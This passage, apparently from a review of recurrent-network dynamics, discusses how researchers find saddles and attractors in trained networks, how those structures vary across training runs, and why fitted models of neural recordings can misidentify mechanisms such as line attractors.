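The size of the state matters more for the search than the number of parameters. EqR represents a Sudoku with 97 tokens of 512 coordinates each and keeps two such states, for a total of 99,328 numbers. Its Jacobian has nearly 10 billion entries, which take up about 40 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. For a language model with 2,048 coordinates per token and a prompt of 500 tokens, the Jacobian would need about 4 terabytes.

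Researchers can search for a saddle without storing this matrix, because minimising the speed function needs only its gradient, which ordinary backpropagation provides. Park and Rusch used *Anderson acceleration*, which combines several recent steps to estimate where the motion would stop, and found correct fixed points for 55% of Sudoku-Extreme puzzles in HRM and about 90% in FPRM. Because this method does not just follow the network's own motion, it can in principle also converge to saddles. Researchers could start either this method or a minimisation of the speed function from the plateaus. For puzzles with both a correct and a wrong attractor, they could also use edge tracking, which needs only forward runs.

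Checking stability is easier in language models because the eigenvalues of the large Jacobian can be computed one block at a time. In the usual design, each token's state depends only on itself and earlier tokens, so the Jacobian is block triangular. Its eigenvalues are those of its diagonal blocks, one per token, and in the example above each block has only about 4 million entries. This shortcut does not apply to a Sudoku model in which every cell can influence every other.

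Each puzzle defines a new dynamical system, and this is the hardest problem to avoid. The flip-flop's 26 fixed points account for all its transitions, but a saddle found for one Sudoku may not exist for the next. In HRM, even swapping digits throughout a puzzle gives a different system, although the puzzle is logically the same. Researchers would need to repeat the search over many puzzles and find what the saddles have in common, for example whether they always correspond to grids with two digits swapped.

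## Do the recovered structures identify the computation?

The results from the other cases, like those for single Sudokus, may not apply beyond the systems in which researchers found them. The cases also differ in how precisely researchers located each structure and whether they tested its role.

| Network | Structure found | Method | Exact or approximate | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-bit memory, 1,000 units | 8 attractors and 18 unstable fixed points | Minimising the speed function | Points nearly exact, list incomplete | Input pulse strengthened in steps, for one of 24 transitions |
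| Request classifiers, 10 or 16 units | 3 to 5 attractors with saddles between them | Minimising the speed function at zero input | Approximate | None |
| Moving-average network, 100 units | Sheet of slow points | Minimising the speed function with a loose cut-off | Approximate | Noise added to the weights |
| Decision network, 100 units | Curve with a saddle between two choices | Fitting a spectral submanifold | Approximate | Inputs and context cue varied |
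| ReLU decision model, 15 dimensions | Boundary through a saddle | Solving and extending region by region | Saddle exact up to rounding, boundary partly approximate | None |
| One-bit memory, 64 units | Boundary between two attractors | Training a function that is zero on the boundary | Approximate | State pushed across the boundary |
| Reservoir computer with two outputs | Remains of two orbits, with a suspected saddle | Lowering the spectral radius in steps | Saddle inferred from trajectories | Readout refitted at each step, saddle not tested |
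| Hierarchical Reasoning Model, 27 million parameters | Correct and misleading resting points | Running from many starting states | Inferred from trajectories | Puzzles and weights varied, no saddle tested |

The 64-unit memory is the only case in which researchers tested the structure they had found by pushing the state itself. Locating a structure precisely does not replace this test. The saddle of the ReLU model is located exactly, up to rounding, but its position alone does not show how close the state comes to it during a decision.

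### From one network to others trained on the same task

Most of these results come from one trained network or a handful. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues examined how much would change with a different architecture or random start. They used three tasks: the three-bit flip-flop, sine waves, and adding up whichever of two noisy inputs a cue selects. For each task they trained 2,880 networks, with 30 random starts for each of the 96 combinations of four architectures, two activation functions, three sizes and four penalties on large weights.

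They first compared the geometry of the networks' activity, using a measure of how closely linear transformations can match two sets of activity. The networks clustered by architecture and activation function. This measure is a poor guide to function, because it could give a trained and an untrained network a higher similarity score than two trained networks with different activation functions.

The dynamics of the flip-flop networks were compared by turning each network into a graph with one node for each fixed point. Each network was started 100 times from just beside each fixed point, and the proportion of runs that ended at another fixed point set the strength of the connection between the two. These graphs were very similar across architectures. A representative network had eight attractors, one for each memory, and saddles with one, two or three unstable directions that led to nearby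 attractors.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues could only compare networks with the same number of fixed points, so they discarded those whose count differed from the most common one. These were less than 10% of the networks, but they were the most likely to work differently. Sussillo and Barak's flip-flop network might have been discarded too. If the most common count is 27, as it is for three independent one-bit memories, their network has too many, because its 16 index-1 saddles imply at least 33 fixed points.

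The other two tasks provide weaker evidence of a shared structure. The sine-wave networks had one fixed point for each frequency, so each graph had a single node and could differ little between networks. The networks that added up inputs all had approximate line attractors, but the arrangement of the slow points varied with the activation function. The vanilla networks stored the total in a single slow mode, while the gated networks used many.

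Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, found much more variety in the solutions. Their simplest example is a two-unit network that starts at (1, 0) and must be at (0, 1) after 10 time units. Training from 10,000 random initializations produced several kinds of solution. One network had an attractor near the target, another had a limit cycle that passed near it, and a third passed through the target before decaying to zero. Some solutions form a continuous family that contains a bifurcation, so two networks with nearly the same weights and equally small errors can have different attractors.

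They then trained 400 vanilla networks of 20 to 50 units on each of three harder tasks. In one, the network receives two pulses 20 to 50 steps apart and must produce its own pulse after the same interval. Four types of solution accounted for 93% of the networks. Some networks time both intervals along the same path, and the second pulse moves the state back to an earlier point on it. Such a network can produce its output before the second pulse if that pulse comes too late. Other networks time the second interval in a different part of state space. In another task, where the network must compare two pulses, some networks remembered the first pulse with slow points and others with limit cycles.

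The type of solution also depended on the architecture. The most common type among GRUs trained on the interval task appeared in none of the 400 vanilla networks, although some types appeared in every architecture.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Turner and colleagues also tested the task of adding up a selected input, and they too found only differences of degree on it. They suggest that the 2019 tasks leave less freedom because the output must be informative throughout a trial, while their own tasks require this only at the end. If they are right, the structures should vary more between training runs in text classifiers, which have to give a label only at the last word, than in networks trained on the flip-flop task.

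In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied 3,400 networks to see what controls this variety. They made four tasks harder by adding independent inputs and outputs, and trained 50 vanilla networks for each condition. To compare two networks' dynamics, they fitted each network's activity with a linear rule that predicts the next state, then measured how much the two rules differed after rotating one to match the other as closely as possible.

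Networks trained on harder versions of a task had more similar dynamics but less similar weights. The weights may have differed more partly because harder tasks also moved them further from their random starting values. When Huang and colleagues doubled the length of the trials or the delay, errors varied less among networks trained on harder tasks. The result for the dynamics supports Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins's *contravariance principle*, which holds that harder tasks leave fewer possible solutions. However, the measure of similarity in dynamics compares activity during the task and does not count fixed points, so it can miss differences in parts of state space that the networks do not visit.

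Even a structure that appears in every trained network may reflect the training method more than the task. Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, studied networks that must reproduce the size z of a pulse after a fixed delay. One solution is a unit whose feedback exactly cancels its decay, so that it holds z indefinitely. Another is a chain:

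da/dt = −a

db/dt = −b + 2.718a

If the pulse sets a to z and b to zero, b then equals 2.718zte^(−t), which reaches z at t = 1. The output is correct at that time, although the only fixed point is at zero and both eigenvalues are −1. The fixed point and its eigenvalues therefore don't identify this network as a memory.

Qian and Pehlevan show that gradient descent from small weights finds a persistent solution, which also keeps the weights small. Minimising the network's total activity instead favours long chains. For a delay τ and N units, this total is at least τ/N, and a suitable chain comes within a factor of about π of that bound. However, chains are more sensitive to noise. If brains must both save energy and limit noise, they may use different solutions from networks trained in the usual way.

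Training can also steer nonlinear networks away from the usual solutions. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) trained networks one after another and penalised activity that resembled that of the earlier ones. The later networks solved the same tasks but had no attracting fixed points or slow manifolds. They kept information in patterns of activity that changed over time. Some performed better than the usual solutions under unfamiliar conditions.

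The structure a network uses can affect which tasks it does well. *Implementing Inductive bias for different navigation tasks through diverse RNN attractors* pre-trained the internal weights of networks to encode either an agent's position or the last wall it had touched. Training on the navigation tasks then changed only the readout. Networks pre-trained on position had approximately continuous sheets of slow points and did better when obstacles blocked the way. Those pre-trained on walls had four separate fixed points and did better when the arena was stretched.

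Generalising from one network requires repeating the analysis over several training runs, as *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* recommends. Testing the networks on longer or unfamiliar trials can reveal differences that do not appear on the training task.

### From a fitted model to the system behind the data

Some of the networks in earlier sections are models of recordings, such as the 668-unit model of mouse motor cortex and the ReLU model of a cortical neuron. Their saddles can help explain the brain only if the recorded system has similar ones, which a close fit to the recordings does not guarantee.

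Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024), in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, tested this with two artificial networks whose mechanisms they knew. Both networks add up an input, one with a line attractor and the other with a chain in which activity passes from one mode to the next. Qian and colleagues then fitted a five-dimensional linear model to recordings of 5% of each network's units.

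Both models reproduced the recorded activity very well, and both appeared to contain a line attractor. The usual score for a line attractor is log₂(τ₁/τ₂), where τ₁ and τ₂ are the longest and second-longest time constants, and researchers have treated scores above 1 as evidence of a line attractor. Both models scored above 6, so their slowest mode lasted more than 64 times as long as the next, whereas the actual chain has equal time constants and would score 0.

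This error arises, for example, in a chain of two units where a hidden unit drives an observed one with weight 1. Each unit has a time constant of 1 and receives independent noise of equal strength. A one-unit model of the observed activity leaves out the hidden input, so the best fit gives the unit a positive connection to itself. With unlimited data, this connection has a strength of 1/3, and the apparent time constant is 1.5. With two hidden units in the chain, the strength rises to 7/15 and the time constant to about 1.9. Qian and colleagues prove that the connection strength approaches 1 as the hidden part of the chain grows, which produces an apparent line attractor.

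If the source network's connections are symmetric, partial observation does not make its longest time constant look longer than it is, and the fitted model recovers a line attractor if the source has a sufficiently accurate one. But if the source is a nonlinear network with low-rank connections, the fitted model can have attracting fixed points and limit cycles that the source lacks. Qian and colleagues therefore recommend testing proposed attractors by disturbing the activity directly.

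Knowing the wiring can also help. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) fitted models to a simulated zebrafish in which one group of neurons drives another. An unconstrained model largely missed the connections between the groups and replaced them with false recurrent connections in the receiving group. A second model, constrained by which connections between the groups could exist but not by their strengths, recovered their signs and relative strengths. It also returned to rest at nearly the correct rate after a disturbance, while the first model oscillated.

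More data does not always establish that a model has recovered the true dynamics. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) concludes that large recordings are necessary, because dynamics reconstructed from very few neurons can differ widely from the true ones even when the form of the equations is known. But *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (2026), on models of the classic equations for the nerve impulse, reports that additional measurements of current made the fitted models agree more closely but did not establish that they were correct, since models that agree may share the same error.

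Researchers can check a fitting method on data from a system they already understand. Versteeg argues in *Comparing networks* that comparisons between models need such data, because similar activity does not necessarily mean a similar computation. He and others from the group behind the Neural Latents Benchmark developed the Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark, published in 2025. In this benchmark, networks trained on known tasks produce simulated recordings. Researchers fit models to these recordings and compare the models with the original networks.

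*A Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark extended to Neural ODE Models of Perceptual Decision-Making* (Duran Urriago, 2025) tested the benchmark on a task in which a network compares two random series of clicks. Measures of how well a model reproduces activity were reliable for all the models tested, but measures of whether its internal states match the true ones were reliable only for low-dimensional models. The paper also compared fixed points and time constants, and found that fitted models could reproduce the data without preserving the original network's time constants.

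In *JEDI*, Jamkhandi, Korojy and colleagues (2026) fitted a model to a network that remembers a direction and responds after a delay, then compared the fixed points of the two. The model generates a different set of recurrent weights for each trial or condition. It explained 94% of the variance in the network's activity, and its slow points formed an approximate ring like the network's. The researchers judged this match by eye from plots, which cannot show whether corresponding points have the same number of unstable directions or similar eigenvalues.

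Another test in the same paper shows how the effect of an input can appear as internal dynamics in a fitted model. Jamkhandi and colleagues drove one network with sine waves of 1 to 10 Hz and fitted recurrent weights at each frequency. The imaginary parts of the fitted weights' eigenvalues grew with the frequency, and they interpret this as evidence that the fit recovered the true dynamics. But the original network had the same weights throughout, and only its input changed. The fitted model has no such input and has to generate the oscillation itself, so its eigenvalues describe the recorded activity but not the cause of the oscillation.

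### From presence to use

Even when an analyst knows all the weights, finding a saddle shows only that it exists. Some saddles, like the one in the moving-average network, play no part in normal trials. The flip-flop network's trajectories visit at least one saddle, but researchers have not measured whether the request classifiers' trajectories come close to theirs when processing sentences.

Trajectories can also visit a saddle without the computation depending on it, since the saddle may only delay them. They can cross the boundary formed by a saddle's stable manifold without coming near the saddle, so an unvisited saddle can still affect the outcome. To show that a network uses a saddle, an experimenter therefore has to alter the saddle or its boundary and check for the predicted change in behaviour.

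Laura Driscoll, Krishna Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, removed units to test whether networks use the dynamical structures found in them. They trained single networks on many tasks and found that different tasks reused the same *dynamical motifs*, such as attractors, decision boundaries and rotations. In networks whose units could not have negative activity, clusters of units implemented these motifs. Removing a cluster impaired some computations much more than others, as one would expect if the network relies on the motifs.

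Removing a cluster of units gives stronger evidence that the network uses a motif than a list of fixed points does, but it changes the flow wherever those units are active, not only in that motif, and can also weaken the input or the readout. Moving a single saddle, as suggested for the flip-flop, would be a more specific test.

Analysts can also overlook a direction that the network uses if activity varies little along it. In the two-unit memory chain described above, b accounts for about 79% of the summed squared activity over a whole run. Yet just after the pulse, a small push to a changes the output at t = 1 by 2.7 times as much as an equal push to b. Qian and Pehlevan also found, in larger networks optimised for low activity, that the directions with the most variance were not those with the most influence on the output. They relate this to recordings from a premotor area, in which directions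 with little variance have a large influence on behaviour. The output's sensitivity to small pushes, which backpropagation can calculate, is therefore a better guide than variance to which directions matter.

### What a correct phase portrait leaves out

A phase portrait shows how the state moves, but not what the states represent. Suppose a network has attractors at −1 and 1 and a boundary at 0. A strong positive pulse could push the state either right or left, and the output could have either the same sign as the state or the opposite sign. All four combinations have the same phase portrait at zero input, but the output matches the sign of the last pulse in two and has the opposite sign in the other two.

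The readout can also make distinctions that the attractors do not, as in the request classifiers with more labels than attractors. To know what a network computes, an analyst therefore needs the readout weights, the directions in which inputs push the state, and the flow under the inputs the network actually receives.

Nor does a phase portrait show which weights produce the flow. Take two rank-one networks of 100 units with mᵢ = 1 for every unit. In one, every nᵢ is 2. In the other, half are 4 and half are 0. On the invariant line, both obey

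dκ/dt = −κ + 2 tanh κ

as in the earlier rank-one example, so they have the same saddle and the same attractors. Now remove 50 units. The first network loses its memory whichever 50 they are, because the feedback falls to tanh κ, which is too weak to support two attractors. The second keeps its memory unchanged if the removed units are those with nᵢ = 0, and loses it if they are the others. Experiments that silence neurons can therefore have different results in networks with identical dynamics along this line.

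### Are dynamics the right level of description?

Supporters of a dynamical account can reply that the weights are the wrong place to look for a computation. Sedler, Versteeg and Pandarinath (2022) describe *computation through dynamics*, a framework that treats the coordinated evolution of neural activity as a key mechanism of biological computation. On this view, weights matter mainly for the dynamics they produce, and many sets of weights can produce the same dynamics.

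Large comparisons of trained networks support this to some extent. In the flip-flop task, the graphs of fixed points varied much less across networks than the geometry of the activity did. Harder tasks made the networks' dynamics more alike but their weights less alike. The dynamics are therefore a better guide than individual weights to what networks trained on the same task have in common.

But networks with similar dynamics during training may still behave differently on unfamiliar trials. Huang and colleagues also varied how much training changes a network's internal features. Larger changes made the dynamics more alike across networks but made their errors on longer trials vary more. They suggest that these networks fitted the training conditions too closely. Turner and colleagues count two networks as different solutions if they behave qualitatively differently on unfamiliar trials,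 even if they agree on all the training trials.

A complete dynamical description of a network consists of its flow under every input, its starting state and its readout. Two networks that share all three always produce the same output, even if their weights differ. A list of fixed points under one constant input is only a small part of that description. How much detail is needed depends on the question. Predicting the effect of a new input or a push to the state requires the flow, the input directions and the readout. Predicting the effect of removing units or training the network further also requires the weights.
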